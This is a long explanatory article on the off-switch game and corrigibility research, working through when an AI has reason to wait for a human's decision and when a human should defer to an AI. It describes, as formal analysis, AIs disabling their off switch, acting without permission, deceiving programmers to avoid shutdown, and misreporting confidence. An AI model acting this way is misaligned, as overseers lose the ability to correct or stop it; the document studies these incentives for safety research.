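# When a human should defer to an AI's judgement: trust thresholds in the off-switch game and related models

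## The off-switch setting and the two decisions in it

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a human and an AI system that the human can turn off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to work out when an AI that pursues a goal would have reason to leave its off switch alone. The human also has to decide when to let the AI's choice stand even though she could stop it. Computer scientists have mostly studied the AI's decision, while philosophers, starting from older questions about when to rely on experts, have mostly studied the human's.

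### One proposal

Suppose an AI can take a single action on behalf of a principal, the person or group (such as a company board) that holds the off switch. The principal gains G if the action turns out well and loses L if it turns out badly. If the AI is off, nothing happens and the payoff is 0.

The AI moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which in the model means bypassing the principal, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose an action and wait for the principal to either allow it or press the switch. Both players receive the same payoff because the model gives the AI the aim of serving the principal's interests.

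| The AI's move | The principal would press the switch | The principal would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | G or −L | G or −L |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | 0 | G or −L |

The principal's choice changes the outcome only in the bottom row, so the AI's decision depends on how good that choice is likely to be. The AI would have no reason to wait for a principal who pressed the switch at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it would have a good reason to wait for one who pressed it exactly when the action would do harm.

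The principal may face either of two decisions. In the first, the AI has already made a proposal, and she must allow it or stop it. In the second, she must decide in advance whether to let the AI choose, without knowing what it will choose or even what the problem will be. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, regard the second as the typical case for AI, since people usually commit to a system before particular problems arise.

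The two decisions also differ in who knows more. In the 2016 game, the human knows how much the action is worth to her and the AI does not, so the AI can learn by waiting. The principal's decision is interesting in the opposite case, where the AI has better information about what will happen and she wants to use it.

### Two meanings of "deference"

Papers on both decisions use the word "defer", but in opposite directions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write of an agent's incentive to defer to a human. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a philosophical critique of their result, explains that the robot defers by proposing an action and waiting to see what the human does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) use the word the same way in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) goes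 a little further and counts it as deference when an AI leaves a decision to humans although it believes it understands the matter better. It compares the AI to a doctor who is sure that a patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but still lets the patient refuse it.

In the other literature, the human defers to the AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is about handing safety research and strategic decisions over to AI systems, and about making sure those systems are not scheming against the people who rely on them. A reader can easily mistake a result about one decision for a result about the other, although "the AI should defer" and "the human should defer to the AI" are nearly opposite recommendations.

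From here on, only the principal *defers*, which means she lets the AI's own choice stand. The AI *waits* when it proposes an action and leaves her free to allow it or press the switch.

### The break-even threshold

We can state when the action is worth taking using three terms from decision theory. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, a credence of 0.7 in rain means thinking rain is 70% likely. *Utility* is a number for how good the principal considers an outcome. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sums up expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

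Let p be the principal's credence that the action will succeed. Allowing it then has the expected value

pG − (1 − p)L,

and pressing the switch has the value 0. Allowing is at least as good when pG ≥ (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) ≥ L, and so

p ≥ t, where t = L / (G + L).

This t is the *break-even threshold*. When the possible gain equals the possible loss, t = 1/2, and the principal should allow any action she thinks is more likely to succeed than to fail. When an action would gain 1 if it succeeds and lose 9 if it fails, t = 9/10. If her credence that it will succeed is 0.8, its expected value is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so she should press the switch.

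The threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not on their size. An action that could gain or lose 1,000 units of utility has the same threshold as one that could gain or lose 1. If the amounts are in money, the thresholds may well differ, because losing one's savings usually hurts more than doubling them helps. Higher stakes therefore raise the threshold only when the loss grows faster than the gain. It then rises quickly toward certainty, so that a loss of 99 against a gain of 1 requires a credence of 0.99.

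Medicine has long used the same calculation. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. It assigns a separate utility to each of four outcomes (treated or untreated, ill or healthy). At the threshold probability p, the benefit of treating an ill patient, times p, equals the harm of treating a healthy one, times 1 − p. This is the equation above with benefit for G and harm for L. Thresholds can also be low. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as performing an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the patient should have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2.

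The medical version also shows how to handle cases where switching off does harm. *ARCHES* gives the example of an AI that runs a city's electrical grid, where shutting it down on one person's word could leave many people to suffer or die. Setting the "off" outcome to 0 still allows for such cases, as long as G and L are measured from that outcome. Suppose an action would gain 1 or lose 9 compared with an ordinary day, and switching off would lose 4. Compared with switching off, success is now better by 5 and failure is worse by 5, so the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and a principal who ignored this harm would switch the AI off too often.

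The same threshold works when gains and losses vary in size, using the average of each. Neth retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. This gives a 60% chance of a gain, averaging 30, and a 40% chance of a loss, averaging 20. The threshold is 20/(30 + 20) = 0.4, which is below the 0.6 probability of a gain. If the assistant had to choose between booking and doing nothing, it should therefore book, for an expected value of 18 − 8 = 10. Whether asking her would be better still is the same question the AI faces in the off-switch game.

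### Which credence to compare with the threshold

The p in the formula must be the principal's credence given everything she knows, including that the AI proposed the action. How much the proposal should change her credence depends on how selective the AI is about what it proposes.

Suppose 60 of 100 possible actions would succeed, but the principal cannot tell which. Before hearing from the AI, her credence that any given action would succeed is 0.6. The AI can partly tell the good actions from the bad, and proposes 54 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones. Once it has proposed an action, her credence that the action would succeed should be 54/62, or about 0.87.

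With a gain of 1 against a loss of 1, deferring on all hundred yields 54 − 8 = 46. Ordering every action herself would yield 20 and leaving the AI off would yield 0, so she should defer. With a gain of 1 against a loss of 9, deferring to the same AI yields 54 − 72 = −18, so she should leave it off. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, but its accuracy is above the threshold for deferring in the first and below it in the second. Whether she should trust it therefore depends on what she stands to gain or lose from the decision.

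The example keeps the AI's proposals the same when the stakes change, but an AI with the principal's own values would change them, and much of the theory builds on this difference. Facing a loss of 9, such an AI would propose only actions it was at least 90% confident would succeed. If it were also calibrated, so that about 90% of the things it rates at 90% come true, at least 90% of its proposals would succeed, and the principal could safely let them stand without working out the threshold herself. She needs to check because the AI's confidence may be inaccurate, or because it may weigh gains and losses differently from her.

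### Where the two lines of work began

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing spoke of keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any goal does worse at it once it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody builds in an instinct for survival.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formalised this as the *shutdown problem*. The problem is to find a utility function under which an AI shuts down when its programmers press a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, passes the same behaviour on to any systems it builds, and otherwise does its normal work. The obvious candidate scores the AI on its work if nobody presses the button and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

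The reward for shutting down is delicate to set. Suppose the work is worth 10 to the AI, the reward is 4, and the chance that the programmers press the button is 50%. Behaving normally is then worth 7 to the AI on average. If it can deceive the programmers so that the chance of a press drops to 10%, but doing so reduces the value of its work to 9, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it does better by deceiving them. If the reward is 20 instead, the AI does better by alarming the programmers into pressing the button. It has nothing to gain either way only when the reward is exactly 10, and then it is merely indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all of their conditions.

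Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the AI's goal to maximising the human's utility, which the AI is uncertain about. It can therefore treat a press of the switch, unlike a power cut caused by lightning, as evidence that the action was a mistake. Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about utility the year before and doubted that it would be enough. They pointed out that an AI told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might be quite uncertain about which drugs produce the most of it and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The two groups disagree over what the AI is uncertain about and whether it treats the human's decision as evidence on that point.

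The principal's side comes from philosophy, where the standard view had been that a person who learns an expert's credence should adopt it exactly. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) showed that this view fails for experts who have some doubt about their own expertise, and they proposed a test based on decisions instead. On their account, a person defers to an expert if, for any decision, they would prefer giving the expert "power of attorney" to deciding themselves. They proved that this preference is equivalent to a condition on the person's beliefs, which they call total trust.

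Their experts include weather forecasters, a person's own evidence and objective chances, all of which supply only opinions, while the person who defers supplies the values. In 2025, Herrmann and colleagues, including Levinstein, applied the framework to AI systems and extended it to cover an AI's own values and its access to options that the principal lacks. Part of their analysis uses the kind of decision described above, a gamble that one accepts or rejects, where rejecting always yields 0. One example is a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. Its gain and loss add up to 1, so its break-even threshold is x. Varying x from 0 to 1 tests an adviser's credence in rain at every possible threshold.

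### What the simplest case assumes

The calculation with t rests on assumptions that real cases often break, and the answer changes in a different way with each of them.

Under *shared values*, the AI and the principal attach the same G and L to the action. If the AI gives the loss less weight than she does, it will propose actions that fall short of her threshold, and better information will not correct this.

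The setting assumes that the AI reports honestly, so the credences it states and the actions it proposes reflect its actual estimates. *The Confidence Game* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a user decides whether to delegate after hearing a report from an agent that may misreport. The agent's payoff rises with the probability that the user delegates, so it has a motive to say whatever makes delegation more likely. If the user never delegates, the agent earns nothing whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to be truthful then either.

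The switch must work, meaning that pressing it brings about the outcome worth 0. If the AI has already disabled it, the principal no longer has a decision to make, so her threshold is of no use.

Garber and colleagues list two further assumptions that the 2016 off-switch game needs. The first is that asking the human doesn't reduce the action's value, so in the table above the action is worth the same whether the AI waits or acts at once. The second is that the human knows everything the AI knows. This assumption simplifies the AI's decision but is a problem for modelling the principal's, because a fully rational human with all of the AI's information would gain nothing by deferring to it.

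## When the AI has reason to leave the decision to a human

An AI that aims only to serve the principal may still be unsure what an action is worth to her. If she knows, and always chooses accordingly, the AI can do no better than to propose the action and let her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for the 2016 off-switch game. The result may not hold when she makes mistakes, because the AI then has to weigh its own judgement against hers.

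### The theorem

Let U be the value of the action to the principal, on a scale where switching the AI off is worth 0. She knows U, but the AI has only a belief about it, which assigns a probability to each possible value. The AI may be unsure what she wants or lack some fact about the situation that she knows.

The AI's expected payoff is E[U] if it acts at once and 0 if it switches itself off, so the best it can expect without waiting is max(E[U], 0).

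If the AI waits, the human allows the action when U is positive, which yields U, and presses the switch when U is negative, which yields 0. The expected value of waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold on average, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0. Together these give

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

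which means that waiting is never worse than the AI's best alternative.

To work out how much waiting adds, let A be the probability that the action is good times its average gain, and let B be the probability that it is bad times its average loss. Acting is then worth E[U] = A − B, while waiting is worth A, because the principal blocks the action if it is bad. If A is larger than B, the AI would otherwise have acted, so waiting adds B. If A is smaller, the AI would otherwise have switched itself off, so waiting adds A. Waiting therefore adds the smaller of A and B, which is above zero whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

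In Russell's hotel example, where the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60, A = 18 and B = 8. Booking at once is worth 10, and asking first is worth 18. Neth also gives a version with a more confident assistant, where the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant still has a reason to ask, but asking now adds only 0.5.

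The same pattern appears when the AI's belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve). Waiting adds more when the curve is wider and less when its mean is further from zero. With a standard deviation of 1, waiting adds about 0.40 if the mean is 0, 0.08 if the mean is 1 and less than 0.01 if the mean is 2. The theorem holds however confident the AI is, but when the AI is very confident, the benefit is so small that almost any complication could cancel it.

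Waiting helps only because the principal's choice depends on U. If she allowed the action with a fixed probability r regardless of U, waiting would be worth r × E[U]. That value lies between 0 and E[U], so the AI would do at least as well by deciding for itself, acting if E[U] is positive and not acting otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth doubts that real AI systems would have the beliefs this comparison requires.

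### An AI that is certain

Suppose the AI is certain that U = 10. Acting at once and waiting for a principal who never errs both give 10. If it is certain that U = −10, switching itself off and waiting both give 0. In both cases, waiting gives the same payoff as the AI's best alternative.

Any flaw in the principal's judgement breaks this tie. If she allows an action worth 10 only 99% of the time, waiting is worth 9.9, so the AI does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI certain of U does best by waiting only if the principal is perfectly rational. The argument depends only on the AI's belief about U, so it also applies to an AI that is certain but wrong.

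An AI could have other reasons to leave its switch alone. For example, its designers could penalize it for disabling the switch, or reward it for shutting down, as Soares and colleagues considered. The theorem covers only the incentive that comes from the principal knowing something about U that the AI doesn't.

That incentive also depends on the AI having no other way to find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines three more assumptions, namely that there is a single round of play, that the human is rational and that getting feedback has no downside. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which an AI works toward a human's goal without knowing exactly what that goal is.)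 The rationality assumption has received the most attention.

### A principal who makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability q and −10 otherwise. The principal decides correctly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. She may err because she is rushed or confused, or because she lacks information that the AI has. Garber and colleagues analyse this last case separately.

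If the AI waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. The expected value is

10qp − 10(1 − q)(1 − p) = 10(p + q − 1).

Acting at once is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1). Waiting is at least as good as acting when p + q − 1 ≥ 2q − 1, which simplifies to p ≥ q. Waiting is at least as good as switching off when p + q − 1 ≥ 0, which simplifies to p ≥ 1 − q. So the AI should wait only if p is at least as large as both q and 1 − q.

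The AI should wait if the principal is at least as likely to be right as the AI would be on its own. The table shows the AI's expected payoff from each move when the principal is right 90% of the time.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Acts at once | Switches itself off | Waits | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9 | 0 | −0.5 | Switch off |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 4 | Wait |
| 70% | 4 | 0 | 6 | Wait |
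| 95% | 9 | 0 | 8.5 | Act |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 8.9 | Act |

An AI that is 99% sure leaves a decision to a human only if that human is right at least 99% of the time. Fewer people meet that standard as the AI becomes better informed, even if their own judgement stays the same. Overconfidence has the same effect, since an AI that is 99% sure will ignore the same people whether or not its confidence is justified.

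The principal can be less reliable and still be worth waiting for when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Suppose the action would gain 1 or lose 9, and the AI is again 99% sure that it is good. Acting is worth 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90, and waiting is worth 0.99p − 0.09(1 − p), where p is the probability that the principal is right. The AI should wait if the principal is right at least about 92% of the time. If the action would instead gain 9 or lose 1, the principal would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. The actions that require a high credence from the principal are therefore also the ones on which an AI with the right goal has more reason to wait.

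### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

People are usually more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a *noisily rational* human, who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

β measures how error-prone she is. As it approaches zero, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit, her choice approaches a coin flip. With β = 5, she would allow an action worth 10 about 88% of the time but one worth 1 only 55%, so most of her mistakes are about actions that matter little.

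Suppose the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting then adds

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how quickly the principal becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. C is the event that she overrules what the AI would have done on its own. The first term is what the AI gains because her decisions carry information about U. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

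The formula follows from an identity for normal distributions, E[U × π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the AI would otherwise act, so we subtract μ, which leaves σ²E[π′(U)] minus μ times the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the AI would otherwise switch itself off, which is worth 0, so we subtract nothing.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a simple rule for the noisily rational human: the AI should wait if and only if

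|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

The AI's mean can be four times as far from zero before it stops waiting if its standard deviation doubles, but only half as far if β doubles. Suppose the beliefs in the two hotel examples were normal, with the same means and the same standard deviation of about 29. An assistant with a mean of 10 would ask any user whose β is below about 42. With a mean of 40, it would ask only if β is below about 10, although a user with a β of 10 would reject a booking worth −10 nearly three times out of four.

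In some cases an AI clearly should not leave the decision to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. There is little uncertainty about what the car should do, and the child could not recognise or fix a problem with its driving. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult passenger with a physical disability, because it depends on the passenger's judgement.

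Making an AI more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait for a human, but too much uncertainty can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a simulation of a designer building an AI for customers with varying preferences, each of whom gives the AI a noisy indication of what they want. The AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. When it was more uncertain than that, it produced less because it made less use of what the customer had told it. The loss was steeper when the AI had more actions to choose from, since it also had to pick a good one to propose.

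### The five statistics

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) looked for a general answer, since real beliefs may not follow a bell curve and real mistakes may not fit Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula. They model a principal who may err as two possible people, one who wants what is good for the principal and one who wants the exact opposite, and chance decides which of them the AI faces. The principal has only two choices, so any mistake means picking the worse one.

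In their analysis, the AI's best move depends on five numbers:

- the probability that the action is good (U ≥ 0)
- the average value of the action if it is good
- the average value of the action if it is bad
- the probability that the principal decides correctly if the action is good
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad

The first three determine the value of acting at once. The value of waiting also depends on the last two, and equals the gains from good actions she allows minus the losses from bad actions she allows by mistake. Waiting is better than acting when the losses she would prevent outweigh the gains she would wrongly block, and better than switching off when the gains she would allow outweigh the losses she would let through.

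The analysis needs two error rates because one kind of mistake can lose much more value than the other. In the first hotel example, booking at once is worth 10. Suppose one user rejects every bad booking but also half of the good ones, so she is right 70% of the time. Asking her is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9, so the assistant should book without asking. A second user approves every good booking but catches only a quarter of the bad ones. She is also right 70% of the time, but asking her is worth 18 − 0.4 × 0.75 × 20 = 12, so the assistant should ask.

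The formula in Wängberg and colleagues' paper multiplies the average gain from a good action by the probability that the principal allows it, which works only if that probability doesn't depend on the size of the gain. Their claim that the five numbers are sufficient for any belief and any pattern of human error is therefore too strong. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 99, and the principal always blocks the small ones and always allows the large ones. She allows half of the good actions, and the average good action is worth 50, so the formula puts the gain from waiting at 25 when the action is good. The true figure is 49.5. The noisily rational human also errs more often when the stakes are small, so for her the five numbers understate the value of waiting. They would overstate it for someone who erred more often when the stakes were large.

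### An AI that learns preferences from data

In the models so far, the AI starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models where that belief comes from. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to another player, who acts on it. Here the principal knows her own preferences, and her message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The AI uses these choices to estimate her utility, then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep things as they are or wait for her to decide.

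The running example is a risotto recipe in which only the amount of butter varies. The principal might tell the AI that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and 7 to 5. From such comparisons, the AI estimates how much she would like each possible amount. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for each amount. More comparisons narrow the margin, but the AI can never determine her exact utilities from them, because many different sets of utilities would produce the same choices.

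The principal can make mistakes both when she sends comparisons and when she later decides on a proposal. In the main version, random noise affects how she values each option, so she is most likely to choose wrongly between options that she likes almost equally. Benavoli and colleagues find that the AI's best move depends on her errors and its own uncertainty.

| | The principal never errs | The principal sometimes errs |
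|---|---|---|
| The AI has no uncertainty | Waiting ties with the best alternative | Waiting is never best |
| The AI is uncertain | Waiting is always best | Waiting is best if her information is worth more than her errors cost |

When the principal sometimes errs, the AI will therefore wait only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone isn't enough to make it wait. Much the same conclusion holds for a principal who makes no random errors but cannot tell apart two options of nearly equal value. The principal normally has no reason to misreport her preferences, because she and the AI are trying to maximise the same payoff.

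Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with randomly generated preferences and 30 noisy comparisons, to test four ways for the AI to estimate the principal's utility. One kept only a single best guess, which they liken to the output of an ordinary neural network, and an AI using it never waited. The other three kept track of uncertainty and led to similar decisions, though some were only rough approximations. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. Their proof supports this for an AI that maximises expected utility, as theirs does. They also assume that the AI knows how noisy the principal's choices are and starts with the correct probabilities for different preferences, though they acknowledge that it is unlikely to have those probabilities in real applications.

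Benavoli and colleagues then add a cost for each message the principal sends. Waiting requires one more message than acting, so an AI with no uncertainty never waits, even for a principal who never errs. An uncertain AI waits only if her answer is worth more than the cost of asking. If a question cost the hotel user 1 unit in time and attention, the first assistant would still ask, because the answer is worth 8, but the more confident assistant would book without asking, because the answer is worth only 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the AI for asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this kind of model by attaching a shutdown instruction to each option, so the principal also communicates whether she wants the AI switched off.

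### Several AIs under one principal

If a company has many AI systems working under one manager, they may not wait for the manager's decision, even if each would when working alone. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied some special cases, including one in which a defending AI faces an adversary. They worked out what the defender would have to believe about the game and the human's rationality to accept oversight. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a broader set of cases in which two AIs choose at the same time.

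In the main example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different AI. Both AIs want the firm to profit, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign. Each AI can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the combined profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone.

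Each AI expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if run alone and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The manager knows the true profits but is noisily rational, with β = 1. The table shows the profit each AI expects, with the first AI's estimate listed first.

| | AI 2 launches | AI 2 waits | AI 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
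| **AI 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **AI 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each AI prefers to wait, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. This agrees with the rule above, because the mean of 0.48 is below σ²/(2β), which is 0.5.

Suppose both AIs plan to wait. The first expects the firm to get 0.39 from this, but 0.41 if it launches instead. If it launches, the second expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. The first still prefers launching, at −0.10, to waiting, at −0.18. Both AIs therefore launch. This is the table's only pure *Nash equilibrium*, a combination in which neither AI would want to change its move alone. Yet both expect the firm to do worse than if they had both waited. The first expects −0.10 instead of 0.39, and the second expects 0.10 instead of 0.40.

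The AIs act because waiting gives the manager a chance to run only the other campaign. The first AI expects that to lose 0.48, while running both would lose only 0.10, and it cannot rely on her to choose correctly. If she never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than launching, since she would always pick the best combination still open to her.

Agrawal and colleagues show that when the other AI is going to act anyway, an AI's decision depends on how much its own action would change the total. If campaign 2 is running, adding campaign 1 changes the profit by 0.4 times the difference between what the two would earn alone. The first AI expects this change to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. By the rule above, it should wait only if the expected change is at most 0.32/2 = 0.16, so it launches. Sharing the budget has reduced its uncertainty much more than its expected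 benefit from acting.

The problem disappears if the actions' values add up. Whatever one AI does then adds the same amount to each of the other's options, so it cannot affect which is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of AIs that would each wait alone will also wait together. But a small departure from additivity can change the result. Suppose one of two AIs expects its action to be worth 0.4, with σ and β both equal to 1, so it would wait if it were alone. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, and the other AI acts, the first expects its own action to add 0.55. That is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts as well.

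The advertising example also depends on the AIs keeping their opposing beliefs. Each knows that the other is pessimistic about its campaign, but neither revises its own estimate in response. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication might help the AIs agree to wait, though it would also let each of them misrepresent its beliefs.

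## What the AI must believe for that result to hold

The off-switch theorem uses the AI's own probabilities to calculate the value of waiting, so the result depends on what the AI believes and how it reasons. Neth objects that an AI may not want the information the principal's answer would give, and that even if it does, it may not trust the answer. Both objections start from a theorem about the value of information.

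### Why free information doesn't hurt

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone facing a choice can expect to do at least as well by first looking at any free evidence. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates this with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A coin toss selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and you may bet on black, winning 3 or losing 1. If you have to decide now, the bet has an expected value of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so it is worth taking. If you can first learn which urn the coin selected, you will bet only when it is the black one, and your expected gain rises to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

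The proof compares two ways of choosing. If you look first, you can pick the best option for each thing you might learn. If you don't look, you have to pick one option for all of them. Writing E for what you might learn and a for an option, this gives

Σ p(E) × max over a of EU(a | E) ≥ max over a of Σ p(E) × EU(a | E),

where EU means expected utility. The right side is the value of choosing now. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to tax policy: a government that sets the best policy for each state separately will do no worse than one that imposes a single policy on all of them.

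Good assumed that the person choosing maximises expected utility and is certain to update by *conditionalisation*, so that after learning E, her credence in anything is her old credence in it given E. Looking is "free" if it changes neither her options nor the value of any outcome. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions, including that her choice must not affect which state of the world is true. An AI's question may not be free in this sense. Neth points out that proposing a hotel could change what the user wants, and worries that an AI might have an incentive to make the user's preferences easier to satisfy.

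### An AI that may not want the answer

Neth's first case is an AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. To value an option, the AI starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the AI is cautious, because squaring a probability between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so possible improvements count for less.

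Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the principal judges it correctly 80% of the time. Waiting for the principal's answer has a 10% chance of yielding −10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 10. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would value waiting at 3. The cautious AI values it at −10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3, so it switches itself off without asking. It does this because it foresees that a misleading yes would persuade it to act. After any yes, it would be 80% confident in the action and value it at −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8.

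Switching off does no harm in this example. But for an AI running an electrical grid, switching off might be the gamble, worth either 10 or −10, while carrying on is certain to be worth 0. The numbers are the same, so the cautious AI carries on without asking.

The second case is an AI with imprecise credences, which uses a range of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for a single one. Bradley and Steele change the urn example so that you know only that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black. Your credence in black is 0.5 before you learn which urn the coin selected. Afterwards it ranges from 0 to 1, because you don't know what that urn contains. If you always choose the option with the best guaranteed expected value, you will then refuse the bet, because its expected value could be as low as −1. Learning which urn was selected therefore leaves you with 0, while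 betting now is worth 1, so you would pay almost 1 to avoid learning it. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule that never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. That rule still allows such payments, so it would not restore a guarantee that the AI will ask.

An AI may also doubt that it will update correctly, since exact conditionalisation can be computationally infeasible in large problems and any physical system can malfunction. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that rationality can require an agent with this doubt to reject free information. The doubt matters less when the AI has more to learn. In the first hotel example, asking is worth 18 and booking at once is worth 10. If the assistant has a probability e of getting the answer backwards, asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, so it should still ask unless e is above about 31%. But for any e above zero, there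 is some decision in which the AI does better by refusing to learn.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which looking at evidence leaves you worse off, even without caution or faulty updating. You glance at a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and can tell where the hand points only to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is even, and you would lose. At every position, what you learn favours the wrong bet in this way. The example relies on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. An AI trying to read a user's hesitation might face a similar problem.

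None of these cases would stop an AI from waiting in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 game. The principal never errs and her decision takes effect directly, so waiting cannot turn out worse than the alternatives. Even a very cautious AI has no reason not to wait, and faulty updating does no damage because the AI has nothing left to decide. Neth's first objection applies when the principal's answer may be wrong, or when the AI hears the answer and then makes the choice itself, as it does when it asks for permission in a chat window and then carries out the task.

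### An AI that doubts the answer

In Neth's second objection, the AI can satisfy all of Good's assumptions. The example is the more confident hotel assistant, which thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. Suppose instead that the user's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. The assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

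A good booking goes ahead with probability 0.9(1 − ε) and is worth 45 on average. A bad one goes ahead with probability 0.1ε and is worth −5. Asking is therefore worth

40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%. At ε = 2%, asking is worth 39.68, so the assistant books without asking.

Good's theorem still holds here, because an assistant that could hear the answer and then decide for itself would lose nothing by listening. At ε = 2%, it would book even after a no. The no would be right about 84% of the time, but a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so booking would still gain about 2.8. Since the answer never changes what the assistant does, listening is worth exactly 40. Waiting is worth less because the assistant gives up the option of overruling her. Neth shows that the analogy Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew with Good's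 theorem therefore fails once answers can mislead.

The limit on ε follows from the previous section's A and B, the action's average gain and average loss, each multiplied by its probability. Waiting is worth A(1 − ε) − Bε and acting is worth A − B, so waiting is at least as good when

ε ≤ B / (A + B).

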